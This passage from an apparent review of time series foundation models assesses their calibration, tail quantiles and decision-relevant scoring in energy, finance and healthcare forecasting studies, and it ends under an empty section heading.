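Chronos-T5 and Sundial are clearly miscalibrated at the 0.99 quantile. Coverage at this level can be too high by at most one percentage point, so nearly all of their error must come from outcomes exceeding the quantile too often. Outcomes should exceed it 1% of the time, but they exceeded Sundial's 12% to 14% of the time and Chronos-T5's 6% to 8% of the time.

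The study notes that the errors of Moirai and Chronos-2 shrink towards the tails and concludes that its findings for the central quantiles carry over, which is too reassuring. The results are compatible with good calibration in the tails but do not establish it. Chronos-2's error falls from 4.6 percentage points at the 0.9 quantile to 1.1 at the 0.99 quantile, but the stated probability of an exceedance falls faster, from 10% to 1%, so the error more than doubles relative to that probability. An average error of 1.1 points also means that, at some steps on some datasets, outcomes exceeded the 0.99 quantile more than twice as often as they should. Chance explains part of this, since even a perfect model would show an average error of about half a point with 200 independent forecasts per step.

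### Heat demand in Munich and Flensburg

A model with the best CRPS can still forecast the upper tail poorly on the data that matter to a particular operator. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) tested the two models on district heating networks in Munich and Flensburg. District heating supplies many buildings with hot water from a central plant. The Munich network has 11 buildings and is growing, while Flensburg's supplies most of the city. The models forecast each day of 2024 hour by hour, using the previous 12 weeks of data and that day's actual outdoor temperature.

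| | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, Munich (kW) | 60.5 | 63.7 |
| CRPS, Flensburg (MW) | 5.62 | 5.94 |
| Pattern of PIT values | too many in the highest bin | shifted towards high values |

Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS forecast heat demand with lower point errors than every locally trained model in both cities, and Chronos-2 had the best CRPS. But in both cities, too many outcomes fell in the highest bin of Chronos-2's PIT histogram, which means that demand exceeded its upper quantiles too often. In Munich, TabPFN-TS's forecasts were too low overall. Raising the whole forecast could correct much of that, but it would not fix Chronos-2, whose problem is concentrated in the upper quantiles.

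Faulty readings are unlikely to explain the excess, because Spoek and colleagues' screening flagged suspicious readings on 24 days in Munich but none in Flensburg, where the same excess appeared. Their histograms combine all hours and seasons, so they do not show when the exceedances happened. Some may have happened when temperatures were changing rapidly, since both models, and Chronos-2 in particular, underestimated demand during one such week in spring.

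Tail performance may be worse in practice, because an operator has only forecast temperatures, not actual ones. In a separate test on 208 days in Munich, replacing actual temperatures with predicted ones raised CRPS by 10% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TabPFN-TS. Spoek and colleagues do not report how this affected the highest bin.

### Value-at-risk and volatility

Goel and colleagues tested the first version of TimesFM on daily returns of the S&P 100 index and 91 of its constituent stocks. They made 2,268 forecasts per series between January 2015 and September 2023, so about 23 exceedances would be expected in each series at the 1% level. The released model predicted only the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, so without fine-tuning they could test it only for 10% value-at-risk. It did significantly worse there than the best econometric model. TimesFM's developers had warned that these quantiles were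 experimental and uncalibrated.

For the 1%, 2.5% and 5% levels, Goel and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on share returns. At the 1% level, the version that forecast one day at a time came closer to the expected number of exceedances than GAS, an econometric model that updates its risk estimate after each return. It was not significantly better than using the 1% quantile of the last 512 days. In pinball loss, it was about as good as GAS.

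Versions that forecast 21 or 63 days at once had about the right number of exceedances but did badly on the tests for clustering, as expected, because such a forecast cannot respond to a crash until the next update. Later versions of TimesFM have different training data and output heads, so the study is now mainly of historical interest for judging TSFMs, but it shows why counting exceedances is not enough.

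*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine TSFMs without fine-tuning with eight econometric models on 50 shares, currencies and futures. The models forecast realised variance, which measures how much a price moved during the day. The main benchmark, Log-HAR, predicts the logarithm of this variance from its recent daily, weekly and monthly averages. Only one TSFM, the very small Tiny Time Mixers, beat Log-HAR at all three horizons, and only by 1.6% one day ahead. The worst TSFM had a loss 54% higher than Log-HAR's. Poor volatility forecasts could also affect the tail.

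Several TSFMs beat Log-HAR on squared error but lost on QLIKE, the loss that Brini used for the main ranking. For a true variance $v$ and a forecast $\hat v$, its usual form is

$$\text{QLIKE} = \frac{v}{\hat v} - \ln\frac{v}{\hat v} - 1.$$

QLIKE loss is 0.31 when a forecast is half the true variance and 0.19 when it is twice the true variance. The TSFMs that did worse on QLIKE predicted lower variances than Log-HAR. Brini scored only point forecasts and did not test value-at-risk, but variance forecasts that are too low would probably cause losses to exceed value-at-risk too often. For example, if a model understates the variance by 20% and returns are normally distributed, losses exceed its 1% value-at-risk on 1.9% of days. Kupiec's test on 500 days of data would fail to detect this about half the time.

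## Evaluations in energy and healthcare

Someone forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand can use a weather forecast and a calendar as well as past demand, while a volatility forecaster has little except past prices. Energy tests of TSFMs differ in whether they supplied this extra information and whether a real operator could have had it. They also differ in how strong the competing models were, which explains some of their contradictory results.

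### Weather as an input

Given weather as a known-future covariate, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 can estimate from past data how demand varied with temperature and apply that relation to tomorrow's temperatures without further training. Operators know the calendar exactly, but they have only a forecast of tomorrow's weather. Many studies nevertheless give the models the weather that actually occurred, usually from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that uses measurements from the whole period.

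Suppose demand rises by 100 megawatts for each degree of cold, and everything other than weather adds a random error with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. Given the true temperature, a good model has a mean absolute error of 80 megawatts. If the temperature forecast has its own independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the total standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{100^2 + (100 \times 1.5)^2} \approx 180,$$

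and the mean absolute error rises to 144 megawatts. An 80% interval that was exactly right in the test, 128 megawatts either side of the forecast, would contain only 52% of outcomes in operation. Perfect weather therefore flatters calibration as well as accuracy. It can also change the ranking, because it helps most the models that rely most on weather, and it helps more at long horizons, where real weather forecasts are poorest.

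The loss can be much smaller than in this example. In the Munich district heating test, using predicted temperatures raised CRPS by at most 10%.

### FETS: 54 energy series

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest energy test. It covers 54 series from nine categories, mostly European and at 15-minute intervals, with forecasts one, two and three days ahead. For most series, the weather input was the latest forecast issued at least nine hours before the start of the horizon, because real weather forecasts take hours to reach users.

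The baselines were random forests and XGBoost, a decision-tree method that often wins energy forecasting competitions. Both were trained on each series' full history, with automatic input selection and 250 rounds of tuning, while the TSFMs received only the context window. The table shows median errors, where each error is the root mean squared error divided by the average absolute value of the series.

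| Data | Chronos-2, past values only | Chronos-2 with covariates | TiRex-2 with covariates | Better of two XGBoost versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | 0.562 | 0.347 | 0.334 | 0.508 |
| Grid flows | 0.441 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.460 |
| Coal, gas and batteries | 0.404 | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.406 |
| Electricity prices | 0.331 | 0.308 | 0.323 | 0.462 |
| National and industrial load | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.052 |
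| Vehicle charging | 0.748 | 0.740 | 0.770 | 0.838 |
| Heat | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.892 |
| Household load | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.783 |
| Balancing services | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| All series | 0.573 | 0.472 | 0.474 | 0.611 |

Covariates cut Chronos-2's error on wind and solar by 38% but made almost no difference for households, heat or vehicle charging. TimesFM-2.5 used covariates badly, and adding them raised its error on national and industrial load from 0.037 to 0.106.

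Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on a single series gave inconsistent results. The fine-tuned model had the lowest error in 18% of all experiments, more than any other method, but its overall median error was 0.599, worse than without fine-tuning. Obermeier and colleagues suggest that it overfitted or lost some of what it had learned in pretraining.

The 17,010 experiments per model provide limited evidence because they reuse 54 series across 35 starting points, three horizons and three context lengths, and the starting points for a 15-minute series span only about seven weeks. A check on a few longer series found no notable effect of season. The normalised error is also unreliable for some balancing services. Germany's manual reserve is active in only 1% to 2% of periods, so the average value in a test window can be close to zero, and in the worst tenth of cases the normalised errors exceed ten million.

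Leakage does not seem to explain the result. None of the 54 series appears in the training collections developers have disclosed. On the ten series least likely to have leaked, including private heat and industrial data, TiRex-2 had a median error of 0.36, compared with 0.38 for Chronos-2 and 0.46 for XGBoost.

The comparison of prediction intervals is much less convincing. XGBoost's 80% intervals typically covered about 31% of outcomes and the random forest's about 1%. The random forest's coverage was so low because all three of its "quantiles" came from models trained to predict the mean. Obermeier and colleagues treat the low coverage as a calibration fault that a conformal correction can address, not as a limit of tree methods. Beating such intervals is little evidence that a TSFM's own intervals are good enough.

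To estimate how predictable a series is before choosing a model, they use a *forecastability index*. A Fourier transform splits the series into $m$ frequencies, and $p_k$ is the share of its variation at frequency $k$. The index is

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k \log p_k}{\log m}.$$

The index is 1 if all variation follows one regular cycle and 0 if it is spread evenly over all frequencies. It is 0.74 for German national load and 0.13 to 0.23 for three individual Berlin households. Across the 54 series, the index had a correlation of 0.80 with the accuracy of the two leading models. A grid operator could use it to decide which series are worth forecasting individually, but it describes each series as a whole and cannot identify the weeks when forecasts will be poor.

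### Holidays on a regional grid

*A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) reports quite different load results. It covers hourly forecasts up to four days ahead for the grid of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, 200 local feeders there, and 287 electricity customers in Portugal. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues trained nine kinds of model from scratch, most of them neural networks, and retrained them every month for the two German datasets. Chronos-2 received weather and holidays as covariates but no further training.

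| Model | Regional grid, mean absolute error (MW) | Regional grid, RMSE (MW) | Feeders, mean absolute error (kW) | Customers, mean absolute error (% of load) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 143.6 | 191.7 | 3.18 | 7.99 |
| Convolutional network | 156.5 | 211.1 | 3.66 | 8.97 |
| LightGBM | 186.0 | 259.8 | 3.49 | 8.86 |
| Chronos-2 | 186.5 | 280.0 | 3.22 | 7.92 |
| Last day of the same type | 355.3 | 487.1 | 5.51 | 10.35 |

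On the regional grid, Chronos-2's mean absolute error was 30% higher than the transformer's, and its RMSE, which gives large errors more weight, was 46% higher. The largest errors fell around holidays. Chronos-2 forecast too much demand before Christmas, kept its forecasts too low after the New Year break, and failed to account for the long weekend after Ascension Day. It also overestimated demand on Good Friday 2024. Hertel and colleagues suspect this was because the previous public holiday fell on a Saturday and hardly changed the load, so the holiday marker seemed unimportant.

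The context window probably explains much of the problem. Chronos-2 can read at most 8,192 hours, or 341 days, so when it forecasts just before Christmas, its input includes no earlier Christmas. The transformer had trained on every Christmas since 2015. A similar but smaller problem occurred in San Diego, where a five-day context window excluded earlier Saturdays. Adding markers for school holidays and long weekends reduced the error only to 180 megawatts.

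Chronos-2 was the most accurate model on the regional grid two to six hours ahead, but the transformer was more accurate at longer horizons. The weather data may explain part of this difference, because the regional test used reanalysis weather even four days ahead, which would favour a model that has learned the effect of weather thoroughly. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that their errors may be unrealistically low because of the reanalysis weather and because operators often receive load readings hours or days late.

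Chronos-2's narrow lead on the Portuguese customers is not a zero-shot result, because its pretraining data include the training part of that dataset. It was significantly better than the transformer for only 14% of the customers and significantly worse for 39%. Its average error was still lower because it did well on the most erratic customers.

The results of FETS and this benchmark differ on aggregated load, probably mainly because they compare different models and average errors differently. FETS includes no neural networks trained on local data, and in Baden-Württemberg such networks clearly beat Chronos-2, while the tree method LightGBM only matched it. FETS also reports medians over short test periods. If a model fails badly on the ten or fifteen days a year around major holidays, the median hardly changes, while an average over two years includes every failure. A grid operator has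 to supply power on those days too, so the two-year average is the better guide.

### Solar, wind and load in Texas

Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, reach the least favourable verdict on zero-shot forecasts. They used five-minute data from ERCOT's Texas grid to test five foundation models from 2024 on eight capabilities, including zero-shot accuracy, generalisation to new sites and the use of weather data. The table shows day-ahead load forecast errors as a percentage of peak load. TFT, a transformer, and LSTM, an older recurrent network, were trained only on the ERCOT data.

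| Model | No local training | 20% of a year | Full year | Full year, tested on other zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 7.77 | 5.11 | 2.82 | 3.11 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 9.18 | 5.08 | 2.86 | 3.03 |
| Tiny Time Mixer | 12.25 | 5.34 | 3.10 | 5.13 |
| TFT | – | 6.81 | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| LSTM | – | 9.15 | 3.76 | 6.24 |

Za'ter and Hodge conclude that foundation models are not ready for operational use without fine-tuning. However, their zero-shot results reflect short context windows more than the capabilities of current TSFMs. The windows were at most twice the forecast horizon, so a day-ahead forecast used no more than two days of history, and a forecast for Monday used only weekend data. In Baden-Württemberg, even Chronos-2 barely beat the simple reference when it had one week of history. The zero-shot test also includes no seasonal naive forecast, so there is no baseline for judging an error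 of 7.77%.

The results on new locations are more useful. In zones outside the training data, LSTM's error rose by two thirds and TimesFM's by a tenth. This is an advantage for an operator who keeps connecting new wind and solar farms. However, Tiny Time Mixer did not have this advantage, and the evidence is limited because Texas has only a handful of load zones.

Some of the solar and wind results after fine-tuning may be wrong, and they need checking before anyone relies on them. Across ten models and five amounts of training data, the reported mean absolute error is always between 0.12 and 0.23 percentage points higher for wind than for solar. Unlike wind output, solar output falls to zero every night, so the gap should vary more across the 50 pairs of errors.

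The solar and wind "measurements" are simulations that convert weather data into power using a model of each plant. They may miss much of what surprises real operators, such as broken inverters or ice on turbine blades. Because weather almost completely determines the simulated output, a forecasting model given the future weather should have made very small errors. Adding weather data lowered Moirai's solar error only from 4.03% to 3.65%, which suggests that the models received only past weather.

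The study also plots stated probabilities against observed frequencies. After a full year of fine-tuning, Chronos-Bolt's points lie close to the ideal diagonal, while the older networks are overconfident. Chronos-Bolt's CRPS for load was 1.72% of nominal, compared with 1.76% for TFT, so pretraining brought little advantage over a good transformer with a year of data.

### Electricity prices

Electricity prices depend on what power plants bid, so yesterday's prices are a poor guide when fuel costs or solar output change. Pan and Aziz Ezzat tested four TSFMs with and without information such as load, solar output and fuel prices. They used prices from a 2014 forecasting competition, which may be in the models' training data, and hourly US prices from 2025, which postdate the disclosed real-world training data. The table shows the 2025 results. CING-LEAR is a regression method designed for electricity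 prices that Aziz Ezzat helped develop.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Pinball loss, 0.1 to 0.9 | Pinball loss, 0.01 | Pinball loss, 0.99 | Mean absolute error, extreme prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR | 3.92 | 1.54 | 0.151 | 0.183 | 7.22 |
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 4.11 | 1.63 | 0.163 | 0.204 | 7.69 |
| CING-LEAR | 4.20 | 1.66 | 0.180 | 0.198 | 7.62 |
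| Automatic ARIMA with covariates | 4.64 | 1.96 | 22.97 | 0.590 | 8.78 |
| Chronos-2, prices only | 4.70 | 1.87 | 0.195 | 0.258 | 9.50 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with covariates | 4.98 | 1.95 | – | – | 9.23 |

In Pan and Aziz Ezzat's evaluation, only two of the eight TSFM variants, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS with covariates, had a lower mean absolute error than ARIMA, although they say that TSFMs generally outperform the statistical methods. Covariates significantly improved these two models but not TimesFM-2.5 or Toto 1.0. FETS also found that TimesFM-2.5 uses covariates poorly, so a model that supports covariates may not benefit from them.

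The average of the Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR forecasts performed better than either forecast alone, so the two methods must make partly different mistakes. An operator who already has a specialised model could get the same kind of gain by keeping it and averaging its forecasts with those of a foundation model.

The study's evidence on leakage is inconclusive. Toto 1.0 was the best TSFM on the 2014 prices but fell behind on the 2025 prices, as would happen if its training data had included the older prices. However, the trained network TiDE beat every TSFM on the 2014 prices and lost to all of them on the 2025 prices, which is the opposite of what leakage would produce. The competition covers only 12 forecast days, so chance could explain either change.

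Of the energy studies, only this one scores TSFMs at the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles. Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR perform about equally well at these levels. ARIMA's loss of 22.97 at the 0.01 level is hard to believe, because its quantile would have to lie on average about 2,300 dollars below the price or 23 dollars above it. Its average loss between the 0.1 and 0.9 levels is only 1.96, so an error in computing the extreme quantiles seems more likely than a real weakness of ARIMA. The study doesn't report coverage, so we can't tell how often prices fell outside the predicted range.

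The last column covers hours when the price was among the lowest or highest 5% of the test year. Because these hours are selected by their outcome, the comparison is subject to the forecaster's dilemma and should not be used to choose the best model. It does suggest that covariates help more when prices are extreme, since they reduced Chronos-2's error by 19% in those hours and by 11% in the rest.

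### Reserve requirements in California

Instead of scoring shortages and surpluses alike, as the public benchmarks do, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, measure the shortage directly. They trained transformers, an LSTM and *state-space models*, which carry a compact memory forward through the series, on two years of hourly load from five areas of California. Their main measure is the reserve that would have covered demand in 99.5% of hours:

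$$R = \text{99.5th percentile of } \max(0,\; y - \hat y).$$

Demand would still exceed the forecast plus reserve in about 44 hours a year. Models with similar average percentage errors needed substantially different reserves, so the operator could not have told from an accuracy ranking which model would require less spending on reserves.

A model can lower this number without becoming better. If it raises every forecast by $c$ megawatts, the required reserve falls by $c$ (as long as $R$ was larger than $c$), but the sum of forecast and reserve stays the same, so the operator still needs as much capacity as before. Hong and Lee call this "fake safety" and found it in practice. In a severe case, training on several quantiles without further constraints increased the average overestimate from 109 to 1,862 megawatts. They therefore add a penalty for bias during training and advise reading reserve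 figures only alongside the average error.

They also report how often a model forecasts too low and how often too high. The second share adds no information, because the two add up to 100% unless a forecast is exactly right. A perfect median forecast is too low half the time, so a high share of underestimates is a fault only if the model was supposed to forecast something other than the median.

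### From power grids to patients

There is much less evidence for healthcare. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) observed that work on forecasting foundation models had concentrated on non-medical data, while clinical foundation models used records such as billing codes and medical reports instead of measurements from intensive care. Later tests by Adler and colleagues on glucose and heart rate included no hospital patients, so they do not show how the models would perform on people whose condition is changing under treatment.

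The energy results suggest that TSFMs may have an advantage with newly admitted patients, who, like newly connected wind farms, have almost no history of their own. A model trained on earlier patients has to apply what it learned to new ones, and in Texas the better TSFMs lost less accuracy than LSTM when they were moved to new zones. Testing whether this holds in a hospital requires keeping each patient's data entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If a patient's early readings are in the training data and later ones are in the test data, a locally trained model can learn that patient's usual heart rate and will score better than it would on new admissions.

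The number of patients also limits how precise a result can be. If coverage varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over 16 patients has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, no matter how many readings each patient contributes. Groups of patients need separate results for the same reason that hours of the day do.

Missing readings complicate average coverage because staff measure sick patients more often. Suppose patients are stable 90% of the time, with a reading every four hours, and unstable the other 10%, with a reading every 15 minutes. A model's 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes in stable periods and 60% in unstable ones. Coverage is 87% when averaged over time but 71% when averaged over readings, because nearly two thirds of the readings come from unstable periods. Both figures are correct, so researchers who report only one should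 specify which.

Coverage also does not show whether a forecast could be used to trigger an alarm. Suppose a patient's glucose falls dangerously low in 2% of half-hour periods, and an alarm sounds whenever the forecast probability reaches 10%. A model that ignores the patient's current state and always forecasts 2% is perfectly calibrated on average, but it misses every event because its forecast never reaches the threshold. The wide but well-calibrated TSFM intervals in the glucose test could have the same weakness. An evaluation has to report both the *missed-alarm rate*, which is the share of events without a warning, and the share of alarms that are false. If a model warned of 90% of these events and raised an alarm in only 5% of the other periods, 73% of its alarms would still be false.

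### Which studies measured reliability

| Study | TSFMs against fitted models | Calibration | Shift or regimes | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obermeier and colleagues | ahead of tree methods | coverage of 80% intervals | seasons, for a few series | no |
| Hertel and colleagues | behind on the regional grid, about level elsewhere | no | errors over time, including holidays | no |
| Za'ter and Hodge | behind without local training, slightly ahead after it | plots | new sites | no |
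| Pan and Aziz Ezzat | level with a specialised method | no | extreme-price hours | 0.01 to 0.99 quantiles |
| Adler and colleagues, health data | about level with ARIMA on glucose | coverage at nine levels | no | 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles only |

TSFMs do best against fitted models at short horizons, at new sites and on large collections of varied series for which nobody would build separate models. Fitted models still do better when a long local record includes events outside the TSFM's context window, such as earlier Christmases. Most models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier (the main exceptions are TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0 in FETS), so newer ones may do better. Even a newer model cannot learn from a holiday outside its context window unless the user supplies the information in another form.

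None of these studies measured coverage on the days when point forecasts were worst. Chronos-2 predicts quantiles, so its intervals in Baden-Württemberg may have widened before Christmas, letting the operator see that the forecast was less certain, or they may have stayed as narrow as on any other weekday. Researchers could check this using Hertel and colleagues' public datasets and code.

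## Choosing measures from the decision a forecast serves

The operator's use of the forecast determines whether wider intervals before Christmas would have helped in Baden-Württemberg. Scheduling generation requires one quantile per hour. Protecting a power line requires the probability of an overload at any time in the day, which hourly quantiles do not give. An evaluation that starts from the decision can measure the quantity that decision requires, and it sometimes ranks the models differently from a benchmark.

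### From costs to a quantile

Suppose each megawatt of shortage costs $c_s$ and each megawatt of surplus costs $c_e$. If the operator holds capacity $q$ and demand $Y$ has the distribution function $G$, the expected cost is

$$C(q) = c_s\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Y-q,\,0)\big] + c_e\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(q-Y,\,0)\big].$$

This is $c_s + c_e$ times the expected pinball loss at level $c_s/(c_s+c_e)$. The true quantile at that level minimises the loss, so the best capacity $q^*$ satisfies

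$$G(q^*) = \frac{c_s}{c_s + c_e}.$$

If a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, the best capacity is the 0.9 quantile of demand. If it costs 99 times as much, the best capacity is the 0.99 quantile. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the same rule for a user who pays for protection in advance, and lists reserve sizing by system operators as one application.

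The table shows the average hourly cost for normally distributed demand with a median of 1,000 megawatts and a 0.9 quantile of 1,150, when a megawatt of surplus costs 1 euro.

| Capacity held | Shortage costs 9 euros | Shortage costs 99 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW (median) | 467 | 4,670 |
| 1,150 MW (0.9 quantile) | 205 | 704 |
| 1,272 MW (0.99 quantile) | 276 | 312 |

If forecasting too low costs 99 times as much as forecasting too high by the same amount, an operator who plans for the 0.9 quantile pays more than twice the lowest possible cost. TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 don't predict any quantile above 0.9, while Chronos-2 and t0-beta predict quantiles up to 0.99.

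The costs also determine which score to use, because the average pinball loss at that one quantile level is proportional to the operator's cost. WQL also includes the loss at eight other levels, which the operator never uses.

The rule assumes a constant cost per megawatt. If an operator can buy the first 100 megawatts of a shortage from a neighbour but has to cut off customers beyond that, the best capacity also depends on how likely demand is to exceed it by more than 100 megawatts, which no single quantile shows.

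*Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) scores capacity decisions directly, using US electricity demand and London cycle hire from 2026. The cost ratios vary by time of day and correspond to quantiles between 0.77 and 0.87. Capacity can change only every three hours and by a limited amount, so even someone who knew future demand would have a loss of 0.268. Decisions based on Chronos-2 had a loss of 0.305, compared with 0.317 for decisions based on past demand at the same hour. The Chronos-2 loss was 4% lower in total but 24% lower after subtracting the unavoidable 0.268 from both, so a decision-based score should be reported with this lower limit. The test covers only 16 dates, and none of its cost ratios corresponds to an extreme quantile.

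### Questions about a whole day

Suppose a power line has a 5% chance of overload in each of 24 hours. The chance of at least one overload during the day could be anything from 5% to 100%. It is 5% if the overloads always strike all 24 hours of the same day. It can reach 100% because 24 times 5% is 120%, enough to give every day at least one overload if they are spread out. In general,

$$\max_h p_h \;\le\; P(\text{at least one overload}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_h p_h\Big).$$

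If the hours are independent, the chance that load exceeds its 95% quantile in at least one of 24 hours is 71% ($1 - 0.95^{24}$). If loads are jointly normal and every pair of hours has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 37%. A model that predicts each hour separately gives the same quantiles in both cases.

*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds for any continuous distributions and identifies which kind of forecast is enough for six common tasks. Sampled trajectories support all six directly. The table shows the extent to which separate quantiles support them.

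| Task | Example | Are separate quantiles enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for one step | Range of demand at 18:00 | Yes, within the predicted levels |
| Band for the whole path | Range that contains all 24 hours with 95% probability | Only with added assumptions or past errors |
| Probability of an event | Chance that weekly demand exceeds the fuel in store | Only with an assumed dependence between steps |
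| Crossing a threshold | Time of the first overload, and how long it lasts | Only with an assumed dependence |
| Total over a period | Energy needed tomorrow | For the average, but not for the range |
| Scenarios | Plausible days for testing a reserve plan | Only with an assumed dependence |

In their practical advice, they treat CRPS as sufficient for totals over a period. It is sufficient for the average total but not for the range of the total because, as they note, the quantile of a sum is not the sum of the quantiles.

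Of the 53 models the survey lists, 28 produce only point forecasts, seven produce a density for each step, seven produce quantiles and 11 produce trajectories. These shares don't represent current TSFMs well, because the list includes networks such as PatchTST that users normally train on their own data. But most of the leading models of late 2026 predict quantiles, so the gap the survey describes remains.

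A user can fill it with a *copula*, a rule for how the steps move together that leaves the distribution of each step unchanged. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, build each path as follows:

1. Draw one standard normal number per step, with correlation $\rho^{|i-j|}$ between steps $i$ and $j$.
2. Convert each number into a probability level, so that 1.28 becomes 0.9.
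3. Read off the model's quantile at that level for that step.

On daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, generating paths this way was 72 times faster for TiRex and 100 times faster for TimesFM than feeding random draws back into the model. The paths were about as good or better.

The method has three weak points. Baron and colleagues set $\rho$ to the correlation between neighbouring values of the series, but a grid operator needs the correlation between forecast errors. Hourly demand follows a smooth daily cycle, so neighbouring values are highly correlated even if the errors are not. The operator can estimate the right correlation from the PIT values of past forecasts. Baron and colleagues also assume an exponential tail to supply the quantiles beyond the model's last level. If a line has a 5% chance of overload and the model's last level is 0.9, the estimated risk would depend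 on that assumption. Finally, a normal copula makes very extreme values at different steps nearly independent, so it can understate how long an extreme lasts. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest using a Student-t copula instead.

### Scores for joint forecasts

The *energy score* extends CRPS to a whole path. With $Y$ and $Y'$ as two independent sampled paths, $y$ as the actual one and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ as the ordinary distance between two paths,

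$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y'\rVert.$$

The *variogram score* compares the differences between steps with the differences the forecast predicted:

$$\text{VS} = \sum_{i<j}\Big(|y_i - y_j|^{1/2} - \mathbb{E}|Y_i - Y_j|^{1/2}\Big)^2.$$

Suppose the outcomes for two hours are always equal and follow a standard normal distribution, but a forecast treats them as independent. Its expected energy score is 0.86, only 7% worse than the correct forecast's 0.80, but its variogram score is 0.96, compared with zero for the correct forecast.

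Real forecasts show the same contrast. In *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) took forecasts by Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on 14 fev-bench tasks, kept the sampled values at every step fixed, and changed only how they were joined into paths. Compared with joining the steps independently, a simple copula improved the variogram score between steps by 22% and the energy score by less than 3%. Using a fixed, high $\rho$ achieved much of the gain from estimating $\rho$ from the data. Someone using the energy score to test whether a model's paths are realistic would hardly notice a serious fault in them.

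The variogram score uses only differences between values, so adding 500 megawatts to every value in every path leaves it unchanged. It therefore has to be used alongside the pinball loss or CRPS.

The *Brier score* is a more direct measure for one well-defined event. It is the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. An operator who cares only about the highest load of the day can avoid copulas by making a series of past daily peaks and having the model forecast that series, but the model's input then leaves out the hourly loads within each day.

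### Peaks on 200 low-voltage feeders

A *feeder* is the cable that supplies a street or a small district. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the load on 200 German feeders at 15-minute intervals, four days ahead, for a year ending in March 2025. Many of the feeders have solar panels and sometimes send power back into the grid.

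Ordinary error measures tell the owner of a cable little about overloads, so they designed a measure modelled on a fuse, which tolerates a high current for a while before it melts. A peak is any moment when the one-hour average load exceeds a threshold, here 40% of the feeder's highest load. *Precision* is the share of predicted peaks that occur, and *recall* is the share of actual peaks that the forecast predicted. The *F1 score* combines them:

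$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correctly predicted peaks}}{\text{predicted peaks} + \text{actual peaks}}.$$

The table shows results for consumption peaks. The last column gives the weighted number of errors per feeder, calculated from the study's precision and recall figures. A missed peak counts 19 times as much as a false one, the ratio at which the 0.95 quantile is the right choice.

| Model | Mean absolute error (kW) | Outcomes in 90% interval | F1, point forecast | F1, 0.95 quantile | Weighted errors |
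|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 3.84 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 10,600 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 4.11 | 62% | 0.73 | 0.67 | 14,500 |
| TabPFN-TS | 4.14 | 93% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 11,500 |
| XGBoost with past load | 4.18 | 81% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 11,300 |
| Same weekday, last four weeks | 5.32 | 58% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 16,600 |

The new measure changed the ranking. Chronos-2 stayed first with point forecasts, but with the 0.95 quantile, Chronos-Bolt came first and the simple weekday rule second, although their intervals had the worst coverage of all nine methods. Chronos-Bolt also came first for peaks in the power sent back.

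This is not a good reason to prefer Chronos-Bolt. Predicting one more peak raises F1 only if its probability of being correct, $p$, is more than half the current F1, because it adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. At an F1 of 0.7, $p$ must exceed 35%. A calibrated 0.95 quantile crosses the threshold once the chance of a peak reaches about 5%, so it predicts far too many peaks for this score. Chronos-2 caught 98% of the peaks that way, but only 38% of the peaks it predicted occurred. A quantile that is too low scores higher because it predicts fewer peaks. According to *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025), Chronos-Bolt outputs only the levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so its "0.95 quantile" lies outside the range it learned.

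Chronos-2 ranks first again when missed peaks are weighted heavily enough to justify a 0.95 quantile. Chronos-Bolt would rank above it at cost ratios below about 10 to 1, but an operator with such costs would also choose a lower quantile from Chronos-2. The F1 score is easy to explain to a management board, as Kaas and colleagues intended, but it has a built-in cost ratio that the quantile has to match.

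The study has other limits. Load was above the threshold about 16% of the time, so the periods above it were busy rather than overloaded. The weather inputs were forecasts made one to three hours ahead, which an operator forecasting load four days in advance would not have.

### How often the decision changes the winner

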